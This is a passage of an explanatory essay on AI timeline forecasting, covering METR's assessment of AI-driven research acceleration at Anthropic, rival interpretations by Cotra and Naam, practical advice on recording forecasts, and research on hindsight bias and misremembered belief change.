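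Lifland and colleagues looked for the reasons their model had been wrong, considering both bad input values and errors in its structure. They describe this analysis as highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, but one of their leading candidate explanations concerns coding by AIs that are close to the Automated Coder milestone. This fits the model's history. The AI Futures Project rebuilt the model in December 2025 and got later dates, and a significant reason was that the new version assumed smaller research speed-ups before coding was fully automated. Those speed-ups then turned out to be larger than the group had forecast.

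Filtering on 1.7x takes METR's estimate as given, but the measurement may also be wrong. Suppose the true speed-up is either 1.7x or 1.3x, and the forecaster still trusts her model, which gives 1.7x a 4% probability. She thinks METR would have a 60% chance of estimating about 1.7x if the true speed-up were 1.7x, and a 10% chance if it were 1.3x. Given METR's estimate, the probability that the speed-up really is 1.7x is then only 20%. To accept METR's figure in full, she has to trust METR much more than the model she then uses to turn the figure into a date.

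That can still be reasonable. The model might have underestimated today's speed-up but be right about how a speed-up of that size leads to a SAR. The simpler methods are a useful check because most don't rely on the model's account of automation. They give dates several months to more than a year later than February 2027, though still much earlier than the group's forecasts in August. But they aren't fully independent of one another, because several use data from Anthropic.

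### How far to trust the 1.7x figure

METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Anyone outside the two organizations has to update their forecast without it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

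An outsider's evidence is therefore mostly that METR reached this conclusion, so she has to ask how likely METR would have been to reach it if progress hadn't doubled. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes wishful reading less likely. But METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) adds that some critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it relies on the company's cooperation.

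The published part of the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how the analyst treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when the comparison includes other companies' models. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Ord also gets about 1.4x, by a different method. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that the rest of the trend is less steep once he allows for that jump.

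If 1.4x is right and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.3. Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for the year, so this would hardly have surprised him. Most of the case for a dramatic revision therefore depends on evidence that outsiders can't see. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. METR also found the doubling more credible because of the hidden evidence.

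Greenblatt said he had been seriously wrong and called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, rather than relying on the lower figure. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to look for problems with METR's result and ended up convinced by it.

Anthropic's position has moved closer to METR's. In August it reported that progress had sped up by a factor of less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed its threshold of two years' progress in one, based partly on what it expects from its next models. The filing is some confirmation of METR's view, since Anthropic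 can see everything it removed from the report, but it comes from the same data.

Even a true doubling on the index might overstate the change in AI research as a whole. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR notes that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

### Cotra's reading of the same report

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's doubling but does not use the AI Futures Model. She works at METR, but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She estimates that AI must be making human researchers about ten times faster for overall progress to double.

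Progress in AI comes from more computing power for training and from better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. If each used to contribute half of the progress, doubling the overall rate of progress requires methods to improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If methods used to contribute two thirds, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

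Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of each. With the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times as much research labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and faster progress uses them up faster. Cotra estimates that after several months at the doubled rate, researchers need a speed-up of about ten times to maintain it.

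Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of up to 12 times in informal polls, and Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with her own estimate. The agreement deserves little weight. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a company doesn't necessarily speed up as much as its individual staff do. Cotra's estimate also depends on treating labour and computing power as equally important, and she says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

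If Cotra is roughly right, AI is helping researchers by far more than the fourfold increase that Redwood Research's post had described in advance as grounds for radically shorter timelines. She considers the METR report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are not much slower, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because her post and their forecasts both start from the METR report, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on her post before she published it.

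### Naam's workplace data

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam says he thinks forecasters give too much weight to benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes real tasks inside their companies. From this data, Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools.

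Time horizons estimated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. Benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier. METR had also warned that an expert might do some of its tasks up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers it timed, but this difference explains only part of the gap.

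These figures are compatible with METR's finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and that it can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. A researcher could work much faster with an AI that reliably finishes only short tasks, if she can give it many of them and check the results. But a SAR has to work without the researcher, so Naam's data are more relevant to that milestone than a benchmark index is. His data don't cover Anthropic, which he criticises for not publishing similar figures.

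He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the explanation, so the two findings don't directly conflict. But if Imas and Garicano are right, AI's share of the acceleration may be well below 80%.

The effect on a timeline depends on whether the gap is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings of the time horizon. Kokotajlo's median estimate in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update was that horizons were doubling every four months, so a forecast based on those horizons would be about 20 months too early. Naam reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If so, the forecaster would have to use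 a slower growth rate as well as add a fixed delay.

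## How to record an estimate so that it can be compared later

Before a forecaster can update an estimate or explain why it changed, she needs to know exactly what it was. A single year in an old notebook is rarely enough. A usable record contains:

- the date on which she made the estimate
- the operationalisation, written out in full
- the conditions she assumed
- at least three quantiles, with a label on any other statistic she reports
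- the probability that the event never happens
- the version of any model she used
- her reasons
- the evidence that would change the estimate

If one of these is missing, a later comparison can show a revision that never happened, or hide one that did.

### The date and the event

The date to record is the day the forecaster made the estimate, which can be long before she published it. AI Impacts collected the answers for its latest survey of AI researchers in December 2024 but published them in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. The median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2042. Anyone who dates this forecast to September 2026 will wrongly assume that the respondents had seen the 21 months of progress made after they answered.

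An estimate should include the full wording of what it forecasts, because a label alone can later be given a different definition. The AI Impacts survey uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the survey's results but defines HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, a much weaker definition that comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom.

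Headline forecasts can also switch from one milestone to another. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project led with Automated Coder, for which Kokotajlo's median was November 2027. In November, Lifland and colleagues led with the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which they all thought would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median for SAR had been the end of 2028, so he had brought it forward by at least a year, but a reader who compared only the headline years could conclude that his forecast hadn't changed.

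The exact wording of the question matters as much as the event. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) what share of the panel would say, by 2030, that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. The average answer was 23%. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected its report after criticism. The two quantities are different, because a panelist could be sure that 23% of her colleagues will choose the rapid scenario and still think it has almost no chance of happening.

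### Mode, median and median parameters

The AI Futures Project reports the mode, the median, and the date its model gives when every input is set to its median value. These three figures are easy to confuse. The third exists only for a model, so an all-things-considered forecast doesn't have one.

Suppose a company plans a wind farm. Permits will take one, two or eight years, and construction will then take one, two or five. The three durations for each stage are equally likely, and the two stages are independent. The table shows the total years in each of the nine cases.

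| | Construction takes 1 year | Construction takes 2 years | Construction takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permits take 1 year** | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| **Permits take 2 years** | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| **Permits take 8 years** | 9 | 10 | 13 |

The median for each stage is two years, so the model gives four years with median parameters. The nine totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 13 years, so the median total is six years and the mode is three. The four-year figure is too early because both stages are skewed towards longer times. For example, fast permits take only one year less than the middle value, while slow permits take six years more.

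If a forecaster reported the mode in January and the median in February, the wind farm's expected completion would appear to move back three years, even if the forecast had not changed. Several newspapers made a similar mistake in early 2026, when they compared the AI Futures Project's old mode with the date its new model gave using median parameters.

The statistic behind a number can also change while the number stays the same, as when the year in the title of *AI 2027* went from being roughly a median to being a mode. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing the scenario. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. The group kept the scenario in 2027 partly because moving it would have taken a lot of work, and partly, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing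 AI 2027*, because 2027 was still his mode.

### Three quantiles and the chance of "never"

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, gives three quantiles for AC from each forecaster.

| Forecaster | 10% date | Median | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

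A record of medians alone can hide large differences between forecasts. Kokotajlo and Halstead have the same 10% date, and their medians are only 14 months apart. But their 90% dates are almost twenty years apart, because Halstead gives much more weight to the possibility that coding automation proves very hard.

Each quantile needs a month and year, or at least "start of" or "end of" before the year. "By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. When Lifland plotted his and Kokotajlo's past medians, he had to place most of them in the middle of the stated year because neither had recorded anything more precise.

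The forecaster should give the probability of "never" separately from the probability of a very late date. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. This is a better public record than most because it includes a definition, three quantiles and reasons for both earlier and later dates. But the remaining 25% covers both "after 2045" and "never". If he later lowered that 25% to 15%, a reader couldn't tell whether he had become more confident that AGI is possible or had only moved some probability from after 2045 to earlier dates.

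### Conditions

A conditional forecast assumes that something will or won't happen. For example, since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has made forecasts that assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than trying to estimate how likely various slowdowns are.

The group's earlier forecasts were not all made under the same condition. Some forecasters were already assuming no slowdowns with non-technical causes, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the supplementary materials implied the forecasts allowed for them.

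An estimate made under a different condition can easily look like a change of view. Suppose a forecaster has one distribution for a world without a deliberate slowdown and another for a world with one. Her overall cumulative probability is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks a slowdown is. If she first reports the no-slowdown probability and later the overall one, the figure can change even though her view hasn't.

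| By the end of | No slowdown | Slowdown | Overall, if a slowdown has a 30% chance | Overall, if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 35% | 5% | 26% | 20% |
| 2029 | 50% | 10% | 38% | 30% |
| 2030 | 60% | 20% | 48% | 40% |
| 2031 | 68% | 30% | 57% | 49% |
| 2032 | 74% | 40% | 64% | 57% |

With a 30% chance of a slowdown, her overall median is March 2031. If she then publishes only her forecast for a world without a slowdown, the published median becomes the end of 2029, about 15 months earlier, although her beliefs haven't changed. If political changes lead her to raise the chance of a slowdown to 50%, her overall median moves to February 2032, even though her view of the technology is the same.

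This makes one of Kokotajlo's revisions hard to interpret. His median for AC moved from mid 2028 in April 2026 to November 2027 in August. In between, the group added new methods, but it also decided that its forecasts would assume no slowdowns. If his April figure allowed for slowdowns, excluding them accounts for some of the roughly seven-month change. Outsiders can't tell whether it did. Two sentences in April stating what the figure assumed would have made this clear.

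A forecaster should also record the wording of the condition. In November the group assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which is slightly weaker than the August condition of development at the fastest feasible pace. A two-month voluntary pause by one company would break the August condition but perhaps not the November one. The forecaster should also write down how likely she thinks the condition is to hold, because nobody can score a conditional forecast whose condition fails.

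### Model versions, reasons and what would change the estimate

A model's website can show a new date even when no forecaster has changed their mind. The AI Futures Project's site originally displayed results based on Lifland's median inputs. After journalists took these for Kokotajlo's view, the group made Kokotajlo's inputs the default. Someone who copied the date from the front page before and after the switch would have recorded a revision that neither forecaster had made. An estimate's record should include the model's version, the person whose inputs it used and the date of the run.

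The model's output should also be recorded separately from the forecaster's own estimate, because the two can differ widely. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* feeds predictions from a forecasting tournament into an Epoch AI model of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI with effects roughly as large as the industrial revolution's. With inputs from superforecasters, people with an excellent record in such tournaments, the model gave a 53% chance by 2070. When the organisers asked the superforecasters directly, they gave 3.75%. For the experts in the tournament, the figures were 65% and 16%. A log that recorded 53% one year and 3.75% the next would show a large drop even if no one had changed their mind.

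The reasons for an estimate are the easiest item to leave out, and they are also the hardest to recover later. Lifland's median for AGI moved from about 2050 in July 2022 to 2038 in January 2024, and to 2035 by mid-2024. He wrote in the group's forecast history that he had forgotten exactly why he made the first change, though it was probably because of faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4. He had also forgotten the reason for the second, but thought it came at least partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines. It would be useful to know for certain, because readers should give much less weight to a change that came from the people around him.

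Kokotajlo did better in February 2025, when he moved his median from 2027 to 2028. He wrote at the time that the main reason was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmark performance and real work. He added that he had probably found it convincing because disappointing results from larger training runs had already shaped his intuitions, a detail few people would remember a year later.

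Writing down in advance what would change an estimate helps readers check later revisions. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update, one of the forecasters said that a clear acceleration in METR's time-horizon trend would bring the dates much closer. The forecaster added that a solid trend in how much AI speeds up programmers would be better evidence than time horizons, and that revenue might also work. Four months later the group added programmer speedup and revenue to its model, so readers can see that it didn't choose them merely because they gave a convenient answer.

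### How the question changes the answer

A forecaster may give two different answers only because the question was asked differently. The best evidence of this comes from the AI Impacts surveys, which ask about some milestones in two formats, either the year by which the milestone has a given probability or its probability by a given year. The two formats should give consistent answers but often don't. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander describes an example from the 2016 survey, which had 352 respondents. When the survey asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images, the answer was 2020. When it asked for the chance by 2026, six years later, the answer was also 50%.

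The surveys also ask about human-level AI in two ways. One question is when HLMI will arrive. The other, at the end of a list of questions about particular occupations, is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts calls this the full automation of labour. The 2022 figure for full automation below comes from *Thousand Authors*, a set of class slides about the 2023 survey.

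| Survey | Respondents | Median for HLMI | Median for full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | about 740 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation in this sense should come no later than HLMI. The gap between the two forecasts is smallest in the latest survey, but even there it is about three times the 19 years by which the HLMI median moved between 2016 and 2024. A forecaster who answered one question last year and the other this year could appear to have moved her forecast by half a century.

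Nobody has fully explained the gap. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is unsure of the cause, though differences in the definitions and questions may contribute. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suggests that the respondents probably didn't think very carefully, or else expected people to keep preferring humans in jobs such as priest or artist. The second suggestion fits less well, because the question is about whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would hire them. Going through a list of real jobs may also remind respondents of obstacles they would overlook when asked about "tasks".

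The respondents' answers about narrower milestones support the idea that they thought hastily. In 2022 they predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a former champion in 2019. Recording the closest thing that already exists to each milestone would help, because the forecaster would have to look for it.

Each survey in the HLMI column asked mostly different people, so the downward trend is not strictly a revision. Only 45 of the 2022 respondents had taken part in 2016. The 2022 survey invited researchers from two conferences, while the latest one drew on six conferences and journals. Of those invited, 10% replied. The trend is still evidence that opinion in the field has moved, but some of the change could come from differences in who answered.

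For an individual, it is safest to answer the same question every time, giving both a probability for a fixed date and a median date. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, uses a fixed date. He gives full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 a chance of just under 30%, up from about 15%. Readers can compare those two numbers directly but can infer little about his median from them. Answers also vary from day to day, so answering again a few days later, without looking at the first answer, shows which changes are too small to mean anything.

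### Where to keep the record

| Method | What it preserves well | How it can change or disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Dated link on a model's website | The full distribution for each milestone | The owner can alter or close the site |
| Forecasting platform | The time of each entry, the question's wording and the score | The platform can clarify the question or shut down |
| Public post | Reasons, conditions and readers' objections | The author can edit or delete it |
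| Private log | Everything, including doubts the forecaster wouldn't publish | She can lose it or rewrite it, and nobody else can check |

The AI Futures Project's model website gives each forecast a link containing the forecaster's name and the date. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used the link to Kokotajlo's 16 August forecast to show what he had believed before METR's report. But if the site ever recalculated old forecasts with a new version of the model, the date in the link would be misleading. The forecast curve also needs an explanation of the forecaster's assumptions, which it doesn't show.

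Forecasting platforms preserve estimates the longest. Kokotajlo began thinking about AGI around 2013, but he and Lifland could find no numbers from before 2018. The 2018 figure survives because he entered it on the forecasting platform Metaculus. But the platform chooses the definition. Lifland notes that the Metaculus question might be settled before TED-AI arrives, though Kokotajlo had roughly TED-AI in mind when he answered it.

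Public posts are the best place for reasons, but authors revise them. The AI Futures Project handled one change well by marking an addition to its December 2025 post with "Added Jan 2026". When it settled its condition in August 2026, it also edited the older supplementary materials to match. It announced the edit, but readers now need an older copy to see what those materials used to imply. The August update also shows some of its numbers in charts hosted by a separate company, so saving only the text would lose them.

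A private log is the easiest kind to keep up, and a forecaster can include things she would hesitate to publish. To show later that she hasn't rewritten it, she can send a copy to a colleague or publish a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any edit would change the hash. The hash proves that the file existed when she published the hash, but not that it was her only forecast, since someone could publish the hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the best one.

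It makes sense to combine these methods. A forecaster can publish the numbers and reasons in a dated post, save a copy of the page with a web archive, and keep the model's files herself.

### An example record

The forecaster from the earlier tunnel example might record her estimate as follows. The details are invented, but the probabilities match her original table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date made | 18 January 2027 |
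| Event | The first passenger train runs through the tunnel. Test trains don't count. |
| Closest thing so far | The crew has dug 40% of the tunnel. |
| Conditions | None. The forecast includes the risk of budget cuts and cancellation. |
| Quantiles | 10%: end of April 2028; 25%: middle of 2029; 50%: end of 2031; 75%: end of 2036 |
| Mode | 2029 |
| Probability by a fixed date | 42% by the end of 2030 |
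| Probability of never | 10% |
| Model | My tunnel model, version 2, with my own inputs, run on 17 January 2027. Median of the runs: March 2031. Date with median parameters: October 2029. |
| Adjustment to the model | Nine months later, because the model leaves out strikes and lawsuits |
| Second attempt | Median of September 2031, on 22 January, without looking at the first |
| Reasons | Digging is on schedule, but fitting out has taken longer than planned in most similar tunnels. |
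| What would change it | If digging ends by June 2028, I would raise the chance of opening by the end of 2029 from 32% to about 50%. If the digging machine stops for more than three months, I would lower it to about 20%. |
| Copies | Public post, web archive, and a file held by a colleague |

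## How well people remember their earlier estimates

Few forecasters keep a full record of their estimates, so most have to rely on memory. People tend to remember an old forecast as closer to what they now know than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight bias* (Vohs, 2012) gives the example of a voter who in August 2008 thought Barack Obama had about a 60% chance of becoming president. After Obama won, the voter concluded that Obama's chances that August must have been at least 80%.

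### The Nixon experiment

In February 1972, just before President Nixon's visit to China, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth gave students in Israel a list of 15 possible outcomes of the trip. The students wrote down a probability for each one, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the United States opening a permanent mission in Peking. Some of these students, and another class, did the same for Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May. After the trips, the students took an unannounced memory test. Fischhoff and Beyth reported the results in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974) and in a journal the following year.

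The students saw the same outcomes in a new order and had to reproduce their earlier probabilities. Students who couldn't remember a figure had to give the one they would have given just before the trip, so the experiment mixes recall with guesswork. The students then marked which outcomes they thought had happened. These answers were useful because the students often disagreed with one another and with the newspapers.

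Some students took the memory test two weeks after making their forecasts, and others nearly four months after. A third group, who had missed the second class, replied by post after nearly eight months. Fischhoff and Beyth counted how many of each student's errors moved towards what the student believed had happened and how many moved away from it. For about two thirds of the students, most errors moved towards it. Without any bias, this share would be about 50%. The table shows the share separately for the two kinds of outcome.

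| Time between forecast and recall | Outcomes the student thought had happened | Outcomes she thought had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 67% | 64% |
| Nearly four or nearly eight months | 84% | 51% |
| All students | about 75% | about 57% |

A longer delay seems to make the bias more common for outcomes that happened. But the delay may not be the whole reason, because the students who waited longer came mostly from different classes.

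The bias was weak for outcomes that didn't happen. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people may barely notice when something doesn't happen, since news reports mostly cover what does. Nixon's trips also produced less than many observers had expected, so some students may have remembered being surprised that an outcome didn't happen.

The errors could be large. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines relating the typical recalled probability to the original one. In percentage points, the recalled probability was 54 + 0.37 × the original for outcomes the students thought had happened, and 7 + 0.63 × the original for outcomes they thought hadn't. A student who had originally given an outcome 50% would typically recall about 73% if she thought it had happened and about 39% if she thought it hadn't. These lines are rough because some of the points used to fit them are based on five answers or fewer.

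When Fischhoff and Beyth combined all the outcomes, the line relating remembered estimates to original ones was 9.4 + 0.87 × the original, so an original estimate of 50% corresponds to a remembered estimate of about 53%. The students' memories therefore look quite accurate on average, and the bias appears only when the outcomes that happened are separated from those that didn't.

The students also remembered being less surprised than their original estimates implied. They believed that 10% of the outcomes they had originally called impossible had happened. But hardly any of the outcomes they remembered rating below 30% had happened.

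Fischhoff and Beyth worry that people who forget their surprises won't learn from them. Suppose someone gave an event a 30% chance, it happened, and she now remembers saying 50%. She may decide to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, and then be unprepared again the next time an event she gave 30% happens.

### How large the bias is in other studies

Later research has found a smaller effect than the Nixon figures might suggest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an overall effect of r = 0.17, which they call small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (d = 0.39). The two results are close, since r = 0.17 is equivalent to a d of about 0.35. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows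 the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it do.

These averages don't measure how much people misremember their forecasts. Many hindsight studies ask people who already know an outcome what they would have predicted, rather than asking them to recall a prediction they made. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also found that "almanac" questions, which ask about facts, can produce an unusually large effect. In one experiment described by Blank and colleagues, people learned where the story of Aladdin came from and then remembered being more confident of the answer than they had been.

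Political experts make the same mistake. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from experts for almost 20 years. According to Collins's *Expert Political judgment*, each expert rated three possible outcomes of an event from 0 to 10, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Tetlock could therefore compare what the experts remembered with their original ratings. Menand's *Everybody's an Expert*, a review of Tetlock's book in *The New Yorker*, reports that they routinely misremembered the probabilities they had given to events that later happened. Menand presents this as part of a general tendency to see the past as inevitable, but doesn't say how large the errors were.

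Intelligence analysts may also misremember their earlier forecasts. According to a chapter published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, analysts rarely seem very surprised by the events they follow, or rarely show it. This is only an impression, and an analyst who hides her surprise may still remember her forecast correctly.

### Rebuilding the old answer, or starting from the new one

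One explanation is that the person can no longer retrieve her old answer and has to rebuild it from what she knows now. Ulrich Hoffrage, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer developed this idea in detail in their RAFT model, proposed in 2000. Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger. She considers clues, such as whether each city has a university, but isn't sure whether one of them does. When she learns that this city is the larger one, she comes to think that it probably has a university. Later, when she tries to recall her first answer, she goes through the same clues but uses this updated belief, so she remembers being more confident in the right answer than she was. In this model, hindsight bias is a side effect of learning, and it doesn't affect someone who can retrieve her old answer directly.

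The other explanation is anchoring, which means starting from a convenient value and adjusting it too little. Fischhoff and Beyth describe two ways this could happen. Someone may try to return to her earlier state of mind but only partly succeed, because she can't disregard what she now knows. Or she may start from how likely the event seems today and adjust towards what she thinks she would have said. In both cases, the recalled figure usually falls between her original estimate and her current one.

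The two explanations often predict the same error, so the Nixon results fit both. Neither requires the person to be vain or dishonest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham also think the main cause is probably how people process information, rather than a motive such as wanting to look good.

### When nobody knows the outcome yet

Forecasts of advanced AI differ from the Nixon forecasts because the event hasn't happened, so there is no outcome to distort the memory. Some early forecast dates do pass, though. The tunnel forecaster gave a 32% chance to an opening by the end of 2029. If no train has run by then, the line for outcomes that didn't happen suggests that she would remember giving about 27%, a small error. If the first train does run in December 2029, the other line suggests that she would remember giving about 66%. Applying these lines to a tunnel is speculative, but it suggests that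 a date passing without the event would distort her memory less than the event itself would.

Forecasters also learn the outcomes of many smaller predictions along the way. For example, people who underestimated leading AI companies' 2025 revenue now know the real figure. If they are like Fischhoff and Beyth's students, many will remember their forecast as higher than it was.

A larger risk for a timeline that is still open is that the forecaster's new estimate will distort her memory of the old one, just as learning the outcome would. Experiments on opinions show that this effect can be strong.

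Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment by Goethals and Reckman (1973). High-school students gave their opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to racially integrate schools. One or two weeks later, they discussed busing in groups of three who all held the same view. Each group also included another student who secretly worked for the researchers and had prepared strong arguments for the opposite side.

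The arguments made students who had opposed busing much more moderate and turned most of its supporters against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions, and reminded them that their recall could be checked against their original answers. Students in a comparison group recalled their opinions accurately. But on average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents remembered opposing it. No student reported that the discussion had changed their position.

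Nisbett and Wilson don't give the average scores, but Wolfe and Williams (2018) do in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. They asked American students to rate their belief that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. They invited only students with strong views on either side, 128 for the first experiment and 117 for the second. Six to eleven weeks later, each student read a one-sided article of about 1,900 words, gave a new rating, and then tried to recall the original one.

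The table puts both sides on the same nine-point scale. A score of 1 means the student was completely sure of her original side, 5 means she was unsure, and 9 means she was completely sure of the other side.

| Experiment and article | Original rating | Rating after reading | Recalled original rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, article against her view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, article for her view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
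| Second, article against her view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second, article for her view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

### How much smaller a revision can look

In the first experiment, students who read an article against their view changed their rating by 1.79 points. The rating they recalled differed from their new one by only 0.44 points, so they remembered about a quarter of the change. The fraction was nearly the same in the second experiment, at 0.44 points out of 1.74.

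Part of this error would probably have occurred even if no one had changed their mind. Wolfe and Williams chose students with strong opinions, and some of them had probably given a more extreme answer than usual on the day of the first survey. Their later answers would drift back towards the middle whatever they read. In both experiments, the students who read an article that agreed with them recalled ratings 0.42 points more moderate than their original ones, which gives a rough idea of the size of this drift.

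Subtracting these students' results from those of the others leaves a belief change of about 1.4 points and a recall error of about 0.9. By this estimate, the others remembered roughly a third of the change the article caused.

Suppose a forecaster has moved her median from 2040 to 2032, and her memory works as these students' did. She would remember her old median as 2034 or 2035. If asked how much her view had changed, she would report a revision of two or three years instead of eight.

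How well people remember their opinions about spanking is a very crude guide to how well forecasters remember their dates. Forecasters may make smaller errors, because someone who has published a median and defended it in interviews will probably remember it better than a student remembers one survey answer. Wolfe and Williams also suggest that some of their students may have made up an opinion when they first saw the question, so they had little to remember. But forecasters' errors could also be larger, because the students had to remember for only a couple of months, while a forecaster may be trying to recall what she thought five years ago.

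People can also overestimate how much their forecasts have changed. Wolfe and Williams discuss the psychologist Michael Ross's theory that people recall an earlier view by starting from their present one and adjusting it for how much they assume they have changed. Most of the errors described above fit an assumption of stability. But a forecaster may believe that she and everyone she knows used to expect AI much later than they do now. If her own median has hardly moved, that belief could lead her to remember a later date than the one she gave and report a revision she never made.

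This makes it risky to correct a remembered estimate simply by moving it further from the present one. Most people probably remember changing their estimate by less than they did, but the right correction depends on what they believe about their own past.

### Forgotten reasons

A forecaster can have a perfect record of her medians and still not know why they changed. Lifland's revisions in January 2024 and mid-2024 are examples. In the AI Futures Project's forecast history, he gives much more definite reasons for later changes.

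In December 2024, he moved his median for AGI to 2032 because early versions of the group's model gave shorter timelines than he had expected and AI systems had scored better than he would have guessed on RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks. In April 2025, he moved it to 2031 after two versions of the model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. In July, he moved it back to 2033, partly because the group had corrected errors in the model.

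Lifland can also explain a change from July 2022, well before the two he has forgotten, so recency may be only part of why the later reasons are clearer. His median moved to about 2050 then because he had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. He knows this because he wrote it down at the time, and the history quotes his words. The more recent reasons also refer to specific model results or test scores, which probably makes them easier to remember than a gradual change in outlook.

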